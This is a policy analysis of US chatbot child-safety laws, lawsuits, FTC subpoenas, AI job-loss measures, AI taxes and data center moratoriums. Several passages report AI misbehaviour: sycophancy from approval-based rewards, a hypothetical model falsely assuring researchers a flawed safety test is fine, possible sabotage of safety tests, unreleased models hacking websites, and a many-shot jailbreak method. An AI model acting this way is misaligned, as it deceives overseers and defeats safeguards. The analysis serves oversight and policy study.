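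The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go much further than SB 243 by keeping minors off AI companions altogether. The table covers the GUARD Act as introduced and New York's S 9051, which the state legislature passed in June 2026 but which needed the governor's signature to become law. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) gives S 9051's maximum fine as $25,000 per violation.

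| Duty | Law or bill | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable user could think otherwise | SB 243 | Product |
| Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | SB 243 | Product or model |
| Tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them to take a break at least every three hours | SB 243 | Product |
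| Take reasonable measures to avoid showing known minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual acts | SB 243 | Product or model |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | SB 243 | Product |
| Report the number of crisis referrals and the company's protocols to the state every year from July 2027 | SB 243 | Product |
| Verify every user's age and keep minors off AI companions | GUARD Act | Product |
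| Say every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human | GUARD Act | Product |
| Not design or offer a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly ignoring, a risk that it will draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide | GUARD Act | Product or model |
| Not offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18 | S 9051 | Product |

Where the table says "product or model", a company could either retrain the model to respond better or, without changing the model, add a second program that detects certain messages and replaces the reply. None of these provisions requires retraining. The GUARD Act's criminal offence, with fines of up to $100,000, comes closest to requiring it, because a developer that tested its model and found such a risk would then know about it. A cynical developer might decide that not testing is safer, although the wording on recklessness should limit that.

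AB 1064, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. A company could hardly have shown that without testing how the model behaves over long conversations. Newsom feared that the condition would amount to a ban.

Congress had not agreed on a national rule by late summer 2026. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the two chambers differed over some of its measures. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online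 Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Like the DEFIANCE Act, the GUARD Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

Senators have also proposed less drastic bills. One from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). John Curtis and Adam Schiff have proposed a federal framework for chatbot providers that covers safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

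State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works at a technology think tank, objects that many of the bills copy age checks and bans from social media law, where they have a poor record. Companies are also trying to shape the bills, and McQue found them seeking definitions that would exempt some of their main products.

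### Faults that begin in training

As written, then, these laws reach little further than the deepfake laws. The grievance itself reaches further because of the kind of fault behind it. An image model that makes a fake nude is doing what the user asked, and a filter can stop it. But a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal teenager is doing something its developer says it didn't want, and the cause lies partly in training.

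Post-training can make a model agree too readily with users, which researchers call sycophancy. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for pleasing people learns to agree even when the user is wrong or in danger. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people so much. The company traced the problem partly to a reward based on users' approval, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* by theinnovationattorney.

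Sycophancy is closely related to reward hacking. A model that gives a teenager the answers he wants might also give a researcher false assurance that a flawed safety test is fine. The second failure would be harder to notice, because no grieving parent would report it, and it is much more relevant to loss of control.

The other alleged fault is that safeguards weaken during long chats. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The Raines cite results that OpenAI released with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o responded acceptably 100% of the time to single prompts about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The longer conversations were also meant to be harder, so length may explain only part of the drop.

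A chatbot whose refusals weaken over a long conversation is also easier to misuse. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that people could get past a model's refusals by filling a very long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. If a lawsuit about suicide leads a developer to test refusals over hundreds of messages, the developer could use the same method to test how its model handles questions about pathogens.

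Some evidence suggests that the pressure changed training. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to train ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It said the new version remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. That figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the company might have done the work without the pressure. Still, no deepfake law has produced a comparable change in a frontier language model.

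### Opening the test records

A design-defect claim also gives outsiders a way to see how a company tested its model. In California, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Alternatively, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Either way, lawyers can demand records of what the company tested, what it found and which safer designs it rejected during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

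The records in Raine could be directly relevant to catastrophic risk. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned testing of GPT-4o to one week so it could launch the model a day before a Google event. They cite press reports that the company's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, called the process "squeezed". If that is right, the rushed testing weakened checks on both the model's safety for suicidal users and its dangerous capabilities.

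Discovery has weaknesses as a form of oversight. Courts often keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, and a case can settle before anyone outside it reads them, as Garcia's did. The records also usually concern an outdated model. OpenAI has released several generations of more capable models since GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

State governments can sustain a legal fight for longer than a bereaved family can. A coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Florida sued the company that month, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also cite sycophancy, too little testing before release, and the intrusion at Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate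 count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

Fourteen months after joining the letter about sexual chats with children, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 attorneys general who told OpenAI in August 2026 to keep every record of the Hugging Face intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). This is only one office, and the intrusion would have attracted attention anyway, but it is an example of officials moving from a consumer grievance to concern about what a developer's models do before release.

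### The FTC investigation

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. On 14 October 2026, it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a probe that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The incidents included unreleased models hacking websites.

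OpenAI said it would ["engage constructively"](Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

After seeking documents, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

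The FTC can act against "unfair" and "deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An unreleased model that breaks into another company's systems may not injure any consumer, so deception looks easier to argue than unfairness. A company that advertises careful testing and doesn't do it may have deceived its customers, but the FTC would have less basis for a deception claim if the company had promised less.

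The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. But its settlements often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, so a settlement on testing or security could act like a rule for AI developers that applies to only one company.

Anger about chatbots and children only partly explains the subpoenas. The FTC's power predates ChatGPT by decades, and Curi describes the subpoenas as one of several government responses to the incidents with unreleased models. The anger helped make AI companies a familiar target for consumer protection officials, but the hacking seems to have prompted these subpoenas.

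### What an age gate leaves alone

A developer can meet many of its duties to children by barring them from its chatbot. Character.AI's restriction on under-18s may protect a lot of teenagers, but it didn't require the company to fix the model that adults still use. An age gate helps less against the lawsuits, because several of the coordinated cases concern adults. It also doesn't remove the need for SB 243's suicide protocol, which applies to users of any age.

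These laws, like the deepfake laws, mostly don't address dangerous capabilities. Making a chatbot less sycophantic might make it more trustworthy, but it wouldn't reduce its capabilities.

The chatbot laws apply even less to a developer's internal use of AI. SB 243 applies to companies that make a companion chatbot available to users, and a design-defect claim requires someone injured by the product. Iowa's count on agent testing and the FTC's subpoenas are the main exceptions so far, and both depend on extending consumer protection law to conduct inside a laboratory. A developer that closed its chatbot to the public and kept training models for its own research would have almost no duties under the chatbot laws.

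## Responses to job loss

Losing work to AI is one of the most common worries in polls, and it is more clearly linked to catastrophic risk than most grievances are, through the idea of gradual disempowerment. Politicians have proposed counting the jobs that AI replaces, supporting the people who lose them, reserving some work for humans, and taxing AI. Most of these measures would change who bears the loss without changing AI companies' reasons to build more capable models.

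### Counting the lost jobs

Employers give very different accounts of how many jobs AI has replaced, depending on who asks. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the United States, or 21% of the total. A year earlier the count was 54,694.

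The WARN Act, a 1988 federal law, requires large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and several states have their own versions. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review.

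Some companies may publicly blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than blaming falling sales. Others may hide AI's role from the state. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

| Measure | Status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed to a mass layoff |
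| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change |
| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 | Whether AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed the legislature in June 2026; sponsors were still urging the governor to sign in August | AI's effects on staff, every year |
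| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in Congress | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and the House in June 2026 | AI-related job effects, every quarter |

The federal bill comes from Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. It would cover major companies and federal agencies, and the Department of Labor would publish the results, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). The bill will lapse in January 2027 if it doesn't pass.

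New York's bill would require more detail than the others. It covers listed companies and, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), businesses with more than 50 employees. They would have to report layoffs, shorter hours, new hires and posts left unfilled because of AI, and explain what they use AI for and how people supervise it. According to 林 (2026), in *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* ("Two New York AI bills to take effect"), they would have 90 days to correct a violation before facing fines of up to $500 a day.

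Unfilled posts matter because a company can shrink its workforce without laying anyone off, by not replacing people who leave. AI may also change what people do at work more than how many have jobs, as experts expected in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), and a layoff form wouldn't record changes in the work itself.

None of these measures changes how anyone trains or tests a model, but they could affect frontier development through politics. Good evidence that AI was replacing people quickly would strengthen the case for firmer rules, and bad evidence could weaken it. A legislator who opposes regulation can already point out that no New York company has reported an AI layoff.

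### Supporting people who lose work

Many of the recent bills in Congress would pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Others would make losing a job less costly. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The bill would also cover more kinds of workers.

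The unemployment rate was 4.3% in March 2026, so it would have to almost double first. That makes the bill a plan for a general crisis. If AI eliminated one occupation while the rest of the economy did well, workers in that occupation might never qualify for the full year.

Workers who lose a job often earn less in the next one, and wage insurance makes up part of the difference. The federal government has offered it to some workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $37,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

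A jobs guarantee and a basic income are much bigger commitments. *NEW POLL* (2026), published by The Argument, found that voters would support either one if AI caused some of the widespread problems they fear. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, cautioned that support depends on whether people imagine a payment of $15,000 a year or $50,000. With about 270 million American adults, the smaller payment would cost roughly $4 trillion a year and the larger one $13.5 trillion. The federal government currently spends about $7 trillion a year in total.

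When polls ask people to choose between jobs and direct payments, more choose jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* found in a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people that 54% wanted the government to prioritise creating good jobs for workers displaced by AI, 17% preferred direct income support, and 15% wanted neither. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) also found more interest in help with the transition than in payments as an alternative, and 80% of Americans polled wanted the government to start preparing such programmes now. The New Republic reported similar support for retraining in a survey of 2,511 working-class voters.

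All three polls came from organisations with something to promote. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the technology think tank ITIF, attacks the Blue Rose survey as a tool for testing Democratic messages. Its best example is a question that offered a choice between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while they eliminate jobs; unsurprisingly, 58% chose the workers. The question about jobs and cash is fairer, though "good-paying jobs" is an attractive phrase. The broad preference for work is believable because it appears in polls from different sponsors, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

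Compensating workers who lose their jobs does little to make frontier models less attractive to build. It may even make them more attractive, because companies face less resistance to replacing staff who have something to fall back on. Faster adoption would then bring developers more revenue.

A jobs programme could weaken the demand for other AI rules. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries from spring 2024. Demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when firms also created new jobs. People seem to object mainly to how the gains and losses are shared. If so, a successful programme would satisfy many of them and ease some of the pressure on AI companies. On the other hand, people who aren't afraid of losing their homes may pay more attention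 to distant risks. The survey can't show which effect would be larger.

If a tax on AI companies paid for everyone's basic income, a government that slowed AI development would also cut its citizens' payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and politicians there find the payments very hard to reduce.

### Reserving work for people

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a group of bills that limit how employers use AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored several of them, lists these among others:

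- Employers may not use AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight and corroborating data (SB 947).
- Licensed health professionals, and not AI, must make clinical decisions (AB 1979).
- California State University may not replace faculty with AI (SB 928), and employees and contractors in public schools must be people (AB 2148).
- Businesses must provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request (AB 1609).

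The rules on teachers protect whole jobs, while the others protect a human decision or conversation, which requires fewer workers. For example, a bank could let AI answer every call and keep a small team for customers who insist on speaking to a person.

Other states have used professional licensing. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, so only licensed professionals may provide therapy there. Proposals to require human operators have been less successful. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy self-driving trucks.

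Unions can also win limits on AI and automation without legislation. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike barred studios from making writers use AI. In 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that rules out fully automated port equipment. Such contracts bind only the employers that sign them, and unions represent one in ten American workers.

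Like other output rules, limits on AI use affect frontier development mainly by reducing developers' revenue. The effect would be much larger if the limits covered most office work. Part of the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI is that it will eventually do work that companies now pay people to do, and investors who stopped believing that would presumably spend less. Nothing in the California package would limit use nearly that broadly.

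Limits on AI use fit the gradual disempowerment argument better, because they keep people in positions where institutions need their cooperation. The most important of these positions are probably in armies, police forces and tax offices, which laws about teachers and call centres do not cover.

### Taxing robots, sales or computing

A tax on automation could slow the replacement of workers by making machines more expensive, and could raise money for the people affected. Kornbluh and Rodney cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that existing taxes weigh more heavily on labour than on capital, so a company can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. On that view, the tax would partly remove an existing subsidy for automation.

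Governments have mostly avoided taxes on automation. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. The same year, South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although companies could still claim most of the deduction.

In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to the government for redistribution. The New Republic reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, supports taxing AI companies to pay for a jobs programme. The public seems receptive. When Blue Rose Research asked how to fund a programme for displaced workers, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% chose a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Respondents who opposed both taxes could only answer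 "not sure".

The effect on frontier development depends on what the government taxes. A tax on physical robots would miss language models. A tax on sales of AI services would cover ChatGPT but not a developer's internal use of its own model, which involves no sale. This tax would also miss companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

A tax on computing would reach further than a sales tax, because it would cover training and internal research as well as customers' use. It would therefore work as an input rule. Like a cap on chips, it would also burden unrelated research, and developers could avoid it by moving their training to countries without the tax. A sales tax is harder to avoid by moving, because it can apply to foreign services too.

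### A 10% tax on AI use

The price of AI is falling so quickly that a modest tax would hardly be noticeable for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for a certain amount of AI work, and the government adds a 10% tax. The bill rises to $1,100, but the untaxed price keeps falling. After *t* years the company pays 1,100 ÷ 13^*t* dollars. This is back to $1,000 when 13^*t* = 1.1, so

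*t* = ln 1.1 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.095 ÷ 2.565 ≈ 0.037 years,

or about 14 days. An employer for whom AI was just cheap enough to replace a worker would have to wait two weeks longer.

The fall in prices slows over time, however. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The next table applies the same formula to these rates and to higher taxes.

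| Tax | Price falls 75-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year | Price falls 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 days | 14 days | 22 days |
| 50% | 34 days | 58 days | 96 days |
| 100% | 59 days | 99 days | 163 days |

Even a tax that doubled the price of AI would delay the replacement of workers by only a few months. The delay wouldn't grow over time, because a constant percentage tax doesn't slow the rate at which the price falls.

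A fixed charge, by contrast, would rise relative to the price of AI as that price fell. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. A charge of 3 cents a question would have been a 10% tax. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, so the same charge would have been 75 times the price. In practice, a legislature would more likely tax units of text or computing time than questions, and the tax would be lower for a model that needed less of either. But a fixed charge could still become a heavy tax without anyone voting to raise it.

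Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are also an imperfect guide to what companies pay for useful work. Companies have to check AI's output and fix its mistakes, and that cost probably falls more slowly. But the tax wouldn't apply to a human checker's wages, so it would be an even smaller share of the total cost.

The calculation leaves out investment, which matters more for catastrophic risk. Although the taxed price soon returns to its old level, it remains 10% higher than it would have been without the tax. Customers buy somewhat less, or the developer absorbs part of the tax, and either way the developer has less money for its next model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the tax cut that spending by a tenth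 and growth continued at the same rate, the company would reach any given level of spending about four weeks later than without the tax (ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.076 years).

That is still a short delay, but it assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If lower expected profits made investors more cautious, and growth slowed from 4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, the company's annual spending would be almost a quarter lower after two years (3.5² is 12.25, compared with 16). A tax on AI use therefore has a larger effect if it changes what investors expect than if it only raises today's prices. A 10% tax probably wouldn't change those expectations by itself, but a law that scheduled steep increases might.

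### What an optimal robot tax optimises

Economists have calculated that a robot tax should be low. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model an economy in which robots replace people who do routine work. The government wants to compensate those people, but it can see only what someone earns, not which kind of work they could do. A robot tax keeps routine workers' wages higher, which leaves less inequality for income tax to correct. The best rate starts at a few percent and falls to zero once the current generation of routine workers has retired, because younger people can choose other occupations.

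Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning rely less on a particular model of the economy in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). They derive a formula for the best tax on robots from the effect of robots on wages at different levels of income. Using evidence on industrial robots in the United States, they find a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising. If AI use were taxed at 3.7%, the fall in its price would offset the tax in about five days.

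Both papers weigh a fairer distribution of income against the output society loses by using fewer robots. Neither includes any harm from the machines becoming more capable, a reasonable omission for machines like welding robots, so their low tax rates are not an argument against a high tax aimed at catastrophic risk. Economists would normally base that kind of tax on the damage an activity is expected to cause and apply it to the activity itself, such as training a more dangerous model. Experts disagree so much about the risk that the right rate could be anywhere from very low to very high.

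### Automating software engineering

If a law stopped companies, including AI developers, from handing software engineering over to AI, it would directly slow the automation of AI research, a driver of catastrophic risk. AI research consists largely of writing software, running experiments and interpreting the results.

The public may be more open to this than to most bans. The Argument found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which it noted are already the most exposed to AI. Respondents were presumably thinking about programmers' jobs, and nothing suggests they had AI laboratories in mind. Support would also probably fall if the question mentioned the cost, because software companies of every kind now rely on AI to write code. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's own spending on AI coding as "soaring".

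A milder law could require a person to review all code before a company uses it. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. Even if AI writes it instantly, the hour of review means the work can go at most five times as fast. The reviewer might also notice if the model was sabotaging a safety test. However, tired reviewers approve code they haven't read, and a company in a race would have a strong incentive to make reviews quick.

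Such a law would be difficult to write. Medicine has licences and a legal definition of practice, but anyone can write software, and programmers have always used tools that do part of their work. A general ban would burden a bakery that wanted a website as much as a company training a frontier model. It would also hinder people who use AI to find and fix security flaws. Legislators who wanted to slow automated AI research could avoid most of these problems by regulating that research at frontier developers, but the law would then do much less to protect programmers' jobs.

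None of the job measures described here would limit how far a developer can automate its own research. Several should apply to AI companies because they are employers. A laboratory in California may not let AI fire a researcher without human oversight, and from July 2027 it would have to say whether AI caused a mass layoff. But a fast-growing company that uses AI instead of hiring more engineers would have no mass layoff to report.

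The New York bill and the federal reporting bill come closer, because they also cover hiring. Under the New York bill, an AI company with an office in the state would apparently have to report research posts it left empty because of AI, how often it used AI, and how people supervised that AI. This could be useful evidence of how much AI research is being done by AI. However, the reports would go to the state's labor department, which would publish only a combined summary. Its staff have no particular reason to look for signs of danger in an AI company's hiring.

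Job loss can also add to support for a rule on developers that doesn't mention jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders listed threats to job security among AI's harms in a Senate speech in early December, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). He called for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. That legislation would apply to frontier developers whether or not they replaced any workers.

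## Opposition to data centers

Residents who block a data center reduce the computing capacity available for training frontier AI models, whatever their motives. The effect on catastrophic risk depends on the size of that reduction, which so far is very small.

### Why residents object

A large data center runs thousands of chips day and night, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. Some centers get rid of the heat by evaporating water. Others use sealed loops and fans, which need less water but usually more electricity. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists noise from cooling systems and generators among voters' worries, along with water, electricity and the land the sites take up. Supporters point to jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

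Concern about water is greatest in dry places. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter, an environmental group has challenged the state's approval of wells to supply it, according to PBS News. Such disputes have brought together conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists.

Other residents object to pollution or tax breaks. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) notes that Black environmental organisers had fought these projects for years before the midterms. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the projected cost of a Texas sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion, according to the research group Good Jobs First. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural people resented hearing there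 was no money for schools while data centers got billions.

### Whether data centers raise household bills

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two main ways. If demand grows faster than supply, the price of power rises for everyone on the same grid. Utilities also build power lines and substations for new data centers, and may spread the cost across all their customers. But if a grid has spare capacity, a new data center can lower bills, because the grid's large fixed costs are shared among more buyers.

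The clearest evidence of an increase comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price by auction. These payments came to $14.7 billion for the year beginning in June 2025, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion to existing and expected data centers. The data center share is roughly $140 for each person the grid serves, though businesses pay part of it.

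By contrast, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that electricity prices, after inflation, tended to fall where demand grew. The two results are compatible, because most American grids had spare capacity in those years, while PJM was running short by 2025. In Virginia, the state with the most data centers, the legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that the industry was paying its share of costs. They also estimated that its growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

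Residents have good reason to worry about future bills where power is scarce, but data centers don't explain most of the increases Americans have already seen. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that data center capacity and demand had risen by nearly 30% by late November, contributing more than a third of the growth in American power demand.

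### How a town can say no

Local governments in most of the United States decide what people may build on a piece of land. A data center often needs a council or planning board to rezone farmland or grant a special permit, usually after a public hearing. Council members may have won their seats by a few hundred votes, so a crowded meeting can change their minds. A council can also pass a moratorium, which stops new applications while the council writes rules.

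Residents of some towns can put data center development on the ballot themselves. On 3 November 2026, voters opposed it in 40 of 41 local measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Earlier counts were lower because some results were still coming in. The measures were spread over ten states. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites energy bills, land use and local control as the main concerns.

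Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell reports that four places there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans. The largest AI campuses need a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more, so a 25-megawatt limit keeps them out as effectively as a ban. But some of the votes elsewhere were only advisory, and a town can ban data centers even if no company has planned one there.

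Texas counties have almost no zoning powers, so opponents who live outside city limits have to pressure the state. This helps explain why Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, changed course after welcoming the industry. The McDowell News' *Data center politics* says an order from Abbott would temporarily halt about 1,800 projects. Many might never have gone ahead anyway, since developers often apply in several places before choosing one.

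### State pauses

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. According to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), she used an executive order while negotiations over broader legislation continued. Maine's legislature had already passed a pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In a letter quoted in Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*, Mills wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project with strong local support.

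The most important pause is in Texas. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that the state began auditing grid connection requests in August and froze environmental permits in September, a freeze that also affected data centers planning to generate their own power. In October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, wants a moratorium to stay in place until the legislature protects household bills, gives communities a say and ends the industry's tax incentives. Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimate that the freeze could last eight months to a year under those conditions. The firm expects Texas to provide close to 30% of new American data center capacity in 2028.

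Other states may follow. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause. But Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, argues that the election won't end the boom. Most new governors want milder measures. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 35% of those elected supported bans or moratoriums and 59% supported regulation or conditions.

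### How much the pauses have delayed

More than 300 local moratoriums were in place by October 2026, but SemiAnalysis found that they were likely to delay only three projects. Those projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, out of 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. The count left out the Texas freeze.

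Most moratoriums did not cover a project's site or the permit it needed, or were not in force when it needed the permit. For example, a project might already have its approvals, or not need the next one until after the pause had ended. Barkin and colleagues say that about three-quarters of the capacity due in the leading 20 states in 2027 is already under construction. Most of the capacity planned for 2028 is not under construction yet, so later pauses could have a larger effect.

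SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and companies and is openly impatient with predictions of delay. A February report by the data firm Sightline Climate was more pessimistic, finding that as many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The report cited shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition, so it doesn't show how much opposition contributed.

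A refusal can also change a project without stopping it. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center complex whose developer wanted city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and most of the planned computing capacity, but switched to a cooling system that uses far less water.

### The federal moratorium bill

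Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop construction everywhere at once. They announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the pause would last until national safeguards ensured that:

- AI is safe and effective;
- workers, and not only the owners of technology companies, benefit from its economic gains;
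- AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

Congress would have to decide when these conditions were met. Under the bill, the pause would end only when a later law "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The sponsors use the conditions to set out what they want from Congress, but a future Congress could end the pause with a weak law or no safeguards at all.

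The bill uses a moratorium on data centers to press for rules on AI developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as an attempt to link the most visible part of AI with the technology itself. A senator who wants the construction jobs back would have a reason to negotiate over safety testing, which otherwise has few eager supporters. But the first condition for lifting the moratorium is vague, and its wording has changed. The March announcement mentioned products that threaten "the future of humanity". The summary in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers instead to long-term economic and social stability.

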